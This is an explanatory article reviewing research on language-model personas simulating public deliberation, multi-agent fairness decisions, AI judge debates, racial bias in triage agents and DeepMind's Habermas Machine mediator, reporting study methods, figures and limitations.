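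The personas also varied too little within each group. On three of the original questions, respondents picked a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4% to 8% of the time, while two such personas did so 46% to 47% of the time. Adding more personas to a panel may therefore add few new views. *Evaluating the Statistical Realism of LLM-Generated Social Science* (2026) reports a similar problem in seven datasets, where models given only brief profiles reduced varied populations to a few simplified types.

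### Discussion with and without other agents

Jang and colleagues then put the personas into groups of six, with three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every persona read the whole discussion and spoke once. After each round, it privately chose a side again.

The transcripts looked like good deliberation. Two other models rated the messages as respectful. The share of messages that responded to a specific earlier point rose from 70% in the first round to 94% in the third. By the end, about three-quarters of the agents had given reasons for both sides, and between 35% and 50% had changed sides. Flechtner also found that agents scored about the same as people on an automatic 0-to-4 rating of how well speakers give reasons and respect one another, with agents averaging 2.94 and participants in a European deliberative poll averaging 2.98.

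But the discussion itself had little effect. Nearly as many agents changed sides in the solo control, and in five of the six models, the average final split differed from the control's by less than half an agent out of six. Hearing from other agents mattered most on the question about environmental penalties, where GPT-6-sol's personas were most divided. An average of 2.5 of the six agents supported stronger penalties after discussion, compared with 1.95 in the solo control.

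Ratings of the transcripts did not show this. Agents talking only to themselves scored at least as well as agents in a discussion on respect, concern for the common good and giving reasons.

The starting positions had little effect either. On six of the seven questions that GPT-6-sol's groups discussed, the groups ended with similar positions whether they began evenly split or unanimous for either side. With a related model, GPT-6-luna, groups whose six members all began by preferring to improve the curriculum ended with all six preferring childcare support.

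When a single line in the first-round prompt told GPT-6-sol's agents which side they supported, the share that changed sides fell from about half to almost none. The jurors in *12 Angry AI Agents*, most of whom had an assigned starting vote, also rarely changed their votes. A designer can therefore make a simulated public look open-minded or stubborn by changing the prompt, whatever the real public is like.

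### The Shin-Kori poll, human and simulated

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it saw presentations and study materials, and after three days of deliberation.

Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real records of the first survey, choosing records that matched the panel on initial opinion, sex and age. Each persona consisted of a person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then discussed the question in 83 groups of six. These are the shares that favored resuming construction, among those who chose a side:

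| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After the solo control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
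| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

The human panel recommended resuming construction, while the simulated discussions with all six models ended with a majority for halting it. Predicting no change from the first survey would have missed the final human figure by 2.2 points, while the closest simulated discussion missed it by 10.1 points.

The table understates how much the human panel changed because its percentages leave out undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% and support for halting from about 28% to 39%, so the balance between the two sides hardly changed. When the agents could also reserve judgment, between 11% and 67% did so at the start, depending on the model.

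Without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming, so the mismatch was not simply due to ignorance of the outcome. Knowing the outcome did not explain the mismatch either, since giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

The agents did better at ranking groups. Where two groups of real respondents clearly differed, the models identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Including each person's party, which the personas in the first test lacked, may have helped. But the agents' support for resuming differed from that of the real groups by 10 to 32 points on average.

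Telling agents how the real person had first answered brought the final results closer to the panel's, with 43% to 54% in favor of resuming, but mostly because the agents adopted the side they were given. Many had preferred the other side after reading the summaries, but 88% to 100% of these agents ended on the side in their instructions.

### Who an agent thinks is speaking

To see how much weight agents give one another, Jang and colleagues showed each Shin-Kori agent an argument against its current position. They kept the argument the same and changed only its stated source. This table shows how many agents switched sides:

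| | Agent's own last message | No source given | An expert | Another participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 93% | 75% | 34% | 18% |
| GPT-6-luna | 92% | 91% | 76% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 43% | 42% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 83% | 37% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 36% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 85% | 42% | 16% | 11% |

People would probably object if someone claimed they had said something they hadn't. These agents' only record of the discussion is the text in the prompt, so they cannot detect a false attribution. An agent may change its position to stay consistent with what it seems to have said, or it may treat the statement as an instruction. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

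A separate experiment on the policy questions supports the idea that agents base their positions on their own earlier messages. No agent switched sides after arguing for the one it was assigned. When the researchers hid agents' own messages before asking for their positions, 47% switched. Hiding the messages of another agent on the same side made no difference.

Agents in the factual debates followed one another much more readily, but they usually faced a majority. Here a single participant disagreed with them, so the two results do not conflict.

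The Shin-Kori simulation left out much of the real event, including its expert presentations, question-and-answer sessions and moderators. The researchers also wrote the agents' summaries themselves, at about 340 Korean characters each. Reading them lowered support for resuming in five of the six models, and longer or differently worded materials might not have done so. The five attributes given to each agent describe a person only roughly, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. For the surveys after the first, they could compare only overall results, because the organizers did not release individual answers. These limits make it hard to say why the simulated poll failed. They matter less for the first test, where the personas had life stories and only had to answer a survey.

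### Earlier evidence of drift to the default

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, found that debating personas drift toward the model's default views. They wrote life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents, who debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent, told only "You are an American", provided a baseline for the model's responses without an assigned party. The agents repeatedly rated the seriousness of each problem from 0 to 10.

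The third agent kept its position, and the partisans moved toward it. When it sided with the Democrats, the Republicans shifted much more. The partisans moved in the same direction when the third agent was absent, and even when Republicans talked only to Republicans. Unlike the groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs, these like-minded agents became more moderate.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the default by training a small model, Mistral 7B, on a Republican persona's answers to 100 political questions, each answered 20 times. With the same life stories as before, both parties' agents now moved toward more Republican positions. This is stronger evidence than the formulas that Probine and colleagues fitted to agents' opinions, because the researchers changed the default and observed a corresponding shift in the agents' positions.

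The models were early ones, and Jang and colleagues' results suggest that newer models have the same weakness.

### America in One Room without the room

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compared five models with the participants in America in One Room. They described each participant with 13 attributes, such as party, age and income, and surveyed the personas before and after giving them balanced briefing materials. On five questions about the opposing party, such as whether its supporters were thinking clearly, hostility changed by these amounts on the scale from 0 to 10:

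| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, DeepSeek's barely changed, and those of the other three models exaggerated the human change by a factor of five to seven. A government relying on GPT-5.1 might conclude that public deliberation makes partisans dislike each other more, while one relying on Gemini would greatly overestimate the effect of a briefing.

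Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility then fell by 0.75 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times as much as it fell among people who had spent a weekend deliberating. Much of a persona's apparent change in attitude may therefore be unrelated to the arguments it reads. Wali and Tayyab think political material makes the models act out stereotypes of partisans, which would explain why GPT-5.1's hostility rose only after the real briefing.

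The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because the people also discussed the issues and questioned experts. But adding a discussion did not reliably help. It reduced GPT-5.1's increase to 0.17, while Gemini's change grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human change.

### Studies that report closer matches

Agents match people better when researchers give them more information about each person. Park, Zou and colleagues, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This score is relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent that scores 85% gets 68% of them right. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of individuals,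 agents given only demographics score about 70% on the same measure.

Interviews may not be essential. In a revised version of their study, Park and colleagues report 83% for agents built from interviews, 82% for agents built from survey answers, and 86% for agents given both. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) gave each agent about 175 of a real person's answers to a European survey of people over 50, then asked it about retirement and money. Agents that knew only seven demographic facts gave answers too close to the average and got too many financial knowledge questions right. Agents given the survey answers did better on both counts but still gave too few extreme answers.

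Another approach is to train a model on survey results, as Imam (2026) did in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, with more than 12 million published results for population groups in about 40 countries. On opinion surveys, the trained model correctly predicted whether a group would be above or below the national figure 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple statistical method. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did about as well without this training.

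These results are much better than the coin-toss accuracy that Jang and colleagues found, but the task was easier because every model received the national result and had only to predict how a group differed from it. Such a model can add detail to a poll, but someone still has to run the poll or supply a good estimate of the national result. Imam founded the company that sells the system.

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write on behalf of individual people in mediated discussions. The training data came from British participants who had written opinions on political questions and critiques of draft joint statements. Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative doesn't need to copy a person's words, as long as the process produces an outcome of equal value to the people involved. They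 report that training such representatives is feasible.

Most of this progress concerns what people think at one moment. A panel that starts with the same opinions as the public may still change them in ways that real people would not. In a pilot study, Flechtner turned real answers from citizens' assemblies into five personas per topic. The personas began with more varied views than the assemblies had. In human assemblies, discussion brought people closer together on both the considerations that mattered and the policies they preferred, but the personas came closer only on the considerations. The pilot covered only 60 discussions with two models, so its results are preliminary.

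### Finding arguments for people to examine

Jang and colleagues advise against using simulated deliberation to predict what a public would decide, but they don't rule out using it to find arguments for people to examine. In their discussions, agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first message and 4.1 by the end. *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (2026) also proposes using simulations to support human judgment, for example by helping to train facilitators.

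This use is easier to defend than simulating a majority, because people can judge an argument on its merits wherever it came from, while the only sure way to check a simulated majority is to ask the public. However, Jang and colleagues had no record of the arguments real people make, so they could not tell which ones the agents missed. Multiple-choice answers also limit what a panel can show, because they cannot reveal views the researcher did not expect, as Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Too Open for Opinion?*. Only 11 of the 53 simulation studies they examined included any free text.

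In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) added AI personas to a three-day student assembly on campus sustainability. The 19 delegates had volunteered and already cared about the subject, so important perspectives were missing. During a one-hour session, a tool running on GPT-4o transcribed their small-group discussions and generated three personas of people whom the assembly's decisions might affect. Each persona had a biography, objected to parts of the discussion and suggested a question for the experts. One was a local business owner who worried that students were overlooking costs.

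Delegates strongly agreed that the tool prompted discussion of missing perspectives, and one described it as "blind spots on demand." Some groups adopted questions about the cost to small businesses. But most of the AI's questions did not make the final list, and delegates found some of them too general or already covered.

Delegates also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had spent the day in other discussions too. The study had no control group, so a simple role-playing exercise might have worked just as well. Fulay and Roy also did not ask business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them fairly, which is the test Stray proposes.

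The greater risk is that organizers will invite fewer real people because they can use a model instead. One delegate warned that the tool could stifle diverse voices "by acting as a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices." The delegate suggested that it list the missing points without presenting them as the views of a detailed persona.

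## Do groups of agents reach fairer decisions than one agent?

A panel might decide fairly even if it cannot predict what the public would decide, if fairness means meeting a stated standard such as doing as much as possible for the worst-off patient. Researchers can then score the decision against that standard without knowing what any real group would have chosen.

Single models could make fairer decisions. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) had four models, all now dated, divide goods among people who valued them differently. The models rarely minimized inequality, though people given the same problems often did. But two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consistently preferred equal divisions when they could pick from a list. A second agent might therefore help by proposing options that the first has overlooked.

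### Two agents ration hospital care

Chaki and colleagues tested this idea with their hospital problem. Two agents had to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, two drugs, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight patients. Agent A received passages from a philosophical work that defends one standard of justice, such as John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* or Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Its partner was either agent B, which had no ethical instructions, or agent C, which was prompted to favor patients who were white, young, male, wealthy or citizens. The agents exchanged proposals for three rounds. The researchers ran 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 patient groups, six standards and two kinds of partner.

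A patient's benefit is the fraction of their needed kinds of care that they receive. Someone who needs surgery, a drug and nursing scores 0.67 if they get only the drug and nursing. Any amount counts as receiving that kind of care, so one hour of nursing adds as much to the score as twenty.

Chaki and colleagues report that in several cases neither agent's opening proposal was ethically adequate, but the joint result met criteria that neither agent would have reached alone. Their published averages do not test this claim, because they score each agent's allocation separately and do not compare it with the opening proposals. This table gives the average benefit of the worst-served patient, which is the Rawlsian measure:

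| Standard given to agent A | A, paired with B | B | A, paired with C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Egalitarian | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Rawlsian | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Prioritarian | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Care ethics (priority to vulnerable and dependent people) | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

Agent B's instructions never changed, but its score ranged from 0.37 to 0.66 depending on which standard its partner had. The biased agent's score varied even more. This is good evidence that an agent with a standard can influence one without it. Partners also influenced agent A, since it always scored lower when its partner was biased.

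Agent A did not follow its own standard very closely. The prioritarian text produced a better result for the worst-served patient than Rawls's text did, and a higher expected number of survivors than Mill's. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models lean toward prioritarianism whichever text they are given. Hosseini and Khanna similarly found that models whose personas cared about a particular kind of fairness did not reliably achieve it.

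All 600 debates included an agent with a standard, so they cannot show that agents find fair solutions without one. The study also had no control in which agent A revised its own proposal alone for three rounds. Agent A outscored its partner in every pairing in the table, so a hospital that had chosen a standard might do just as well by giving it to one agent and using that agent alone.

### One debate in numbers

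In the debate that Chaki and colleagues publish in full, agent A had Mill's text and agent B had no ethical instructions. The numbers in the first three rows identify patients:

| | Available | A's opening | B's opening | A's final | B's final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care beds | 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
| Ventilator | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Surgery slots | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 7 | 1 and 7 | 1 and 7 |
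| Units of drug A | 45 | 45 | 40 | 50 | 53 |
| Units of drug B | 35 | 35 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| Nursing hours | 60 | 60 | 56 | 56 | 56 |

Agent A's opening proposal used all the available resources. It gave an intensive-care bed to patient 3, a nine-year-old with organ failure and a 51% chance of survival. Agent B proposed giving that bed to patient 5, a 22-year-old with a brain injury and an 84% chance of survival, and giving the child the ventilator instead. It also proposed giving a surgery slot to a patient with multiple fractures instead of one waiting for a joint replacement. Agent A accepted all these changes in the second round.

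Agent A also followed its partner in giving no drug A to patient 8, a 90-year-old with pneumonia, which freed 5 units. It then gave 10 units to patient 6, who had a drug-resistant infection, bringing the total to 50 units when the hospital had 45. Agent B later raised the total to 53, and neither agent corrected the mistake. The benefit of the worst-served patient fell from 0.50 in agent A's opening proposal to 0.25 at the end, and nursing hours became slightly less equal.

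The agents agreed on who would get the beds, the ventilator and the surgery, but the hospital could not carry out either of their final plans. Chaki and colleagues present this debate as a failure, and it may not be typical. However, their statistical tests excluded plans that exceeded a limit, so the tests compare the agents only in debates that produced workable plans.

Debates with the biased agent ended in less agreement. In one, the biased agent began by giving four patients nothing. After an egalitarian partner objected, it offered them small amounts of drugs and nursing but still no surgery. Chaki and colleagues describe the benefit as limiting damage, since the biased agent made concessions without adopting its partner's values.

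### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The title *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* refers to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules for combining several people's rankings into one. Suppose three people rank three hospital plans, X, Y and Z:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | X | Y | Z |
| Bo | Y | Z | X |
| Cleo | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Majority voting goes in a circle and produces no ranking. Arrow asked whether another rule could always produce one while meeting these conditions:

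- If everyone ranks X above Y, the group does too.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how its members order those two, and not on where they place Z.
- No member's ranking always decides the group's.

He proved that with three or more options, no rule can meet all the conditions for every possible set of rankings.

A points system shows how a reasonable rule can fail. Suppose first place earns two points, second place earns one, and third place earns none. Three people rank the plans X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, Z, X. Plan Y wins by seven points to X's six. If the last two people move Z to the bottom, X wins by eight points to seven, even though nobody has changed which of X and Y they prefer.

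This theorem shows only that every rule fails for some set of rankings, so good compromises in 600 debates, or any larger number, could not refute it. It also does not mean that a rule will fail in any particular case. Majority voting, for example, works well whenever the rankings do not form a circle.

Discussion can help because participants may change their rankings after hearing one another's reasons, which the theorem does not cover. If they come to see the plans as ordered from least to most expensive, and each prefers plans closer to their favorite, majority preferences no longer form a cycle. But if they still disagree at the end, somebody has to choose a rule for combining their views, and the theorem applies to that rule.

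Chaki and colleagues claim less in the paper than in its title, writing that deliberation "navigates rather than resolves this constraint". They also attribute the agents' failure to reach fully fair outcomes to the theorem, but this does not follow. Agent C discriminated because it was prompted to, and the agents handed out too much of drug A because neither added up the total correctly.

### Groups become more willing to harm one person to help many

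Agents can also move toward a moral standard that nobody gave them. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on dilemmas in which harming someone would benefit more people. Agents rated how acceptable the harmful choice was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Some answered alone. Others discussed the dilemma with one or two copies of the same model for six rounds, aiming to agree, and then gave a private rating.

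Groups approved more of harm in "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. Their odds of giving a rating above any chosen point on the scale were about 1.8 times those of a lone agent. If a lone agent had a 30% chance of rating an act above the midpoint, for example, an agent in a group would have a 44% chance. There was no significant change in "impersonal" dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that diverts the harm. The size of the shift depended on the model:

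| Model | Odds of a higher rating in a group, compared with alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.2 times |
| QwQ | 2.0 times |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.0 times |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 times (clear only in groups of three) |

In one published discussion, an enemy doctor tells a parent to choose one of two children for a fatal experiment, or he will take both. Over twelve successive ratings, the agents' score for the choice rose from 2 to 6 and never fell. Their private ratings afterwards were 7 and 6. The first message already mentioned that the parent was acting under duress, a strong reason not to condemn the choice. In later messages, the agents mostly praised and repeated earlier ones, and several times they suggested that the situation's "complexity" called for a still higher score.

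In personal dilemmas, the models' average solo ratings ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, below the midpoint of 4. Discussion raised the ratings, so the shift was not group polarization, which would have lowered them further.

Human groups also become more utilitarian in such dilemmas. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a study by Rokosz and colleagues that attributes this shift to greater attention to consequences rather than weaker respect for moral rules. The models differed from people and from one another. On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models became more willing to endorse direct harm as a means to a good end. Keshmirian and colleagues also mention growing impartiality between strangers and familiar people as a possible cause, but their results by model do not support this well, since no model's impartiality score clearly rose and three fell.

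The shift also depends on the task. In dilemmas about causing harm by doing nothing, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less utilitarian in groups. People do not always shift toward the greatest total benefit either. Keshmirian and colleagues mention an experiment in which discussing how to share limited resources drew people's attention to the worst-off.

The lone agents also answered only once, while the groups wrote for six rounds, so some of the shift may have come from reconsidering the dilemma rather than from discussing it with other agents.

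A group that accepts more harm for the greater good is fairer by a utilitarian standard, but less fair by one that protects each individual from being used for others' benefit. The group has not become bland, since it takes a firmer position on a hard question. The concern for users is that the same model would give different moral advice depending on whether it answered alone or in a panel.

Groups of agents can be more uniform in their choices than groups of people, even when both favor the same principle of fairness. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to repeat an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which groups choose how to distribute income before learning who will be rich or poor. Human and AI groups both favored maximizing overall income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst-off. The AI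 groups chose this principle much more consistently, but their choices depended on the model and the language of the personas.

### Debate among AI judges

Developers often use language models to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. A fair judge should not change its verdict for irrelevant reasons. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted how often the verdict stayed the same after four kinds of change. They swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one without improving it, added a claim that most people preferred one, or had the judge reason through the task before assessing the answers.

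In the debates, a judge gave a verdict, a critic challenged it, and the judge could revise it over three rounds. The researchers used nine pairings of four models on two sets of questions. After one round, verdicts had become less consistent for every kind of change:

| Change | Average fall in consistency after one round |
|---|---|
| Reasoning first | 11.1 points |
| Order of the answers | 9.4 points |
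| Longer answer | 8.4 points |
| Claimed majority preference | 4.4 points |

Further rounds made little difference. Larger models had the same problem. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself on one set of questions, its verdicts stayed the same when the order changed 82% of the time before debate and 72% after one round.

Results were better when several models judged the answers separately and a "meta-judge" either picked one of their verdicts or wrote its own. Consistency was on average only 1.4 points lower than with a single judge, and sensitivity to the order of the answers did not clearly change. When GPT-4o-mini wrote a verdict after reading those of four models, it was less sensitive to order than when it judged alone, with consistency on one set of questions rising from 79% to 85%.

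These results do not prove that debate makes judges more prejudiced. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which could make verdicts unstable in every direction. Running an identical debate twice would show how much of the inconsistency is random. A judge may also change its verdict for good reasons after working through a question.

The critic's own weaknesses also affected the results. Ma and colleagues tried using a model modified to ignore the order of the answers as the critic. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on one set of questions was 83%, compared with 79% alone and 65% after debating an ordinary copy of itself. Llama 3.3 was also more consistent than with ordinary critics, but on one of the two sets it was still less consistent than alone. Adding the modified model to the meta-judge's pool made little difference, because the meta-judge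 did not favor its verdicts over the others.

A panel of agents can be more or less accurate than a single agent. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, compared a single agent with a panel of three copies of one model at checking whether evidence supported a claim. Across six datasets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points higher than the single agent's to 4.4 points lower. The panel and the single agent used different variants of the model, so debate may not explain the differences. Within the panel, second-round arguments added little new, and much of the change came from agents becoming more or less willing to accept claims in general.

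### A bias that every agent shares

Averaging agents' answers can cancel errors that point in different directions, but not a bias they all share. Okawa found that even a slight shared bias can spread through a group, and *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) warns that small prejudices can build up as agents pass work to one another.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested this on 120 real emergency-room cases. They gave models records that were identical except for the patient's race and asked them to rate how urgently the patient needed care on a five-level scale. When agents worked alone, changing "White" to "Black" altered the rating in 6% to 11% of cases, usually toward more urgent care for the Black patient. With Llama, 99 changes favored the Black patient and 11 favored the White patient.

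Teams of five agents then discussed each case for two rounds before a final step combined their answers. Wang and colleagues tried five models and four patterns of communication, from every agent reading all the others to a chain. The average gap favored Black patients in all 20 combinations. It was small, at most 0.07 of a level, equivalent to moving seven patients in every hundred up one level. But every model had at least one pattern that left the gap at least as large as it was among separate agents, and no pattern reduced the gap for all the models.

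Adding a fairness instruction to the final step did not help, nor did removing references to race from its input, because the agents' numerical recommendations were already biased. No agent could notice this bias, because each team saw only one version of the patient's record, and an urgency rating of 2 looks equally reasonable whether the record lists the patient as "Black" or "White".

Wang and colleagues therefore gave agents in the same team different versions of the same patient's case. When all five agents could read one another's answers, the racial gap fell by 67% to 94%, but the gap is measured differently for these mixed teams than for ordinary ones. An ordinary team's gap is the difference between its two final decisions, one for each version of the patient. A mixed team makes only one decision, so its gap is the difference between the recommendations of agents that read "Black"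 and those that read "White". The team's final decision cannot depend on the patient's recorded race, because the last step uses only a version without demographic details. The smaller gap shows that the agents' recommendations also became more alike across races.

### When a group improves on its members

These studies differ in who chose the standard, how the agents differed and whether one view had a head start:

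| Study | Who set the standard | How the agents differed | View with a head start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaki and colleagues | Researchers, for one agent | One had an ethical text | Neither agent outnumbered the other | The other agent's allocation improved, but some plans were unworkable |
| Keshmirian and colleagues | Nobody | Copies of one model | Mild disapproval of harm | More approval of harm |
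| Ma and colleagues, debate | Researchers, as consistency | Judge and assigned critic | The judge's first verdict | Less consistent verdicts |
| Ma and colleagues, meta-judge | Researchers, as consistency | Several models judging separately | None built in | Nearly as consistent as one judge |
| Wang and colleagues, ordinary teams | Researchers, as equal treatment | Copies with the same record | More urgent care for Black patients | The gap remained |
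| Wang and colleagues, mixed teams | Researchers, as equal treatment | Different versions of the patient | The same lean, but visible in the discussion | A smaller gap |

Differences between agents seem to help when they are relevant to the mistake the group is likely to make. An agent given an ethical text could object to a plan that neglected someone, and agents that read different versions of a patient's case could reveal the effect of race. An ordinary critic was told to disagree but was no better placed than the judge to assess the answers. Replacing it with a critic that the order of the answers could not influence made debate much less harmful.

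An initial lean affects the outcome most when all the agents share it, because none of them then has a reason to object. It does not always predict the outcome, since the agents in the moral dilemmas began by disapproving of harm and became more accepting of it.

Setting a standard in advance lets others check whether agents followed it, though it does not ensure that they will. Some of these checks need no deliberation. For example, an ordinary program could have rejected a plan that gave out 53 units of a drug when the hospital had 45.

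## When an AI writes a joint statement for people, whose views survive?

People can reject a joint statement that an AI mediator writes for them. But because a statement has limited space, one that most participants approve may still leave out what some of them care about most.

The best-studied AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

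### From five opinions to one statement

Participants work in groups of about five and never talk to one another. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 statements on the group's behalf.
3. A second, smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
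4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winning statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's choice.
6. Each person privately criticizes the chosen statement. The system then writes revised statements that take the critiques into account, and the group ranks those too.
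7. The participants say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

The researchers trained both models for this task, the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly and the predicting model on how earlier participants had ranked drafts.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. A draft that beats each of the others wins. If the results form a circle, like the preferences for the three hospital plans in the previous section, the method compares chains of victories and measures each chain's strength by its narrowest victory. Nearly identical drafts cannot split the vote under this method, which is useful when one model writes all 16 drafts.

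### An election among three drafts

Suppose three people want to lower the voting age to 16 and two want to keep it at 18. The model writes three drafts:

- Draft A lowers the age for all elections now.
- Draft B lowers it for local elections and reviews the results after five years.
- Draft C keeps the age at 18.

| Participant | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwen | A | B | C |
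| Hugo | A | B | C |
| Iris | B | A | C |
| Jon | C | B | A |
| Kay | C | B | A |

Most of the people who want a lower voting age prefer draft A. But Iris, Jon and Kay all rank B above A, so B beats A by three votes to two. B also beats C by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one person ranks it first. If each participant had voted only for a favorite, A and C would have tied and B would have come last.

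But the method does not protect a minority from a united majority. If Iris also preferred A to B, A would beat both other drafts and win, even though Jon and Kay like it least. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) suggests that mediators could use a veto rule that lets any group of voters block a share of the drafts roughly proportional to the group's size. Jon and Kay could then block A, and the other three could block C. B would win whether or not Iris preferred it to A.

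### What the experiments found

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler, Bakker and their co-authors formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write statements for the other five. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their text. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed its statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for length (the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105).

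Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements. But they saw no clear difference in how fairly the two summarized the opinions, or in whether they included the minority's view. The LessWrong explainer *habermas machine* points out that the human mediators were amateurs from the same pool as the other participants. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. The machine's designers put more weight on its speed, since it writes a statement in seconds.

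Participants' critiques improved the statements. In the three main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements were written without using the critiques. Groups still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

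The participants' own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of the group on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other. A group split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person switching to the larger side in every fifth discussion. In the first main experiment, the share of discussions in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

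Another set of participants read and rated one another's opinions without receiving a joint statement, and their level of agreement did not change. The joint statement therefore seems to matter, but a person might write it just as well, because views converged to a similar extent in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's text.

The researchers repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly in 2023. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits people for such assemblies, selected 200 participants who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and considered nine questions, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly usually hears. Agreement rose about as much as before. On five questions, participants in separate groups tended to move the same way:

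| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for the first two shifts than for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change.

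Separate groups might move in the same direction because they find the same arguments convincing, or because the model's default leaning influences them all. The researchers checked whether groups whose statements leaned toward "agree" moved further toward "agree", and found no clear link. This makes a large bias less likely, but a test of about 125 discussions could easily miss a small one. It would also miss a mediator that took a balanced position but presented one side's arguments more persuasively.

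### How the minority can gain weight and lose members

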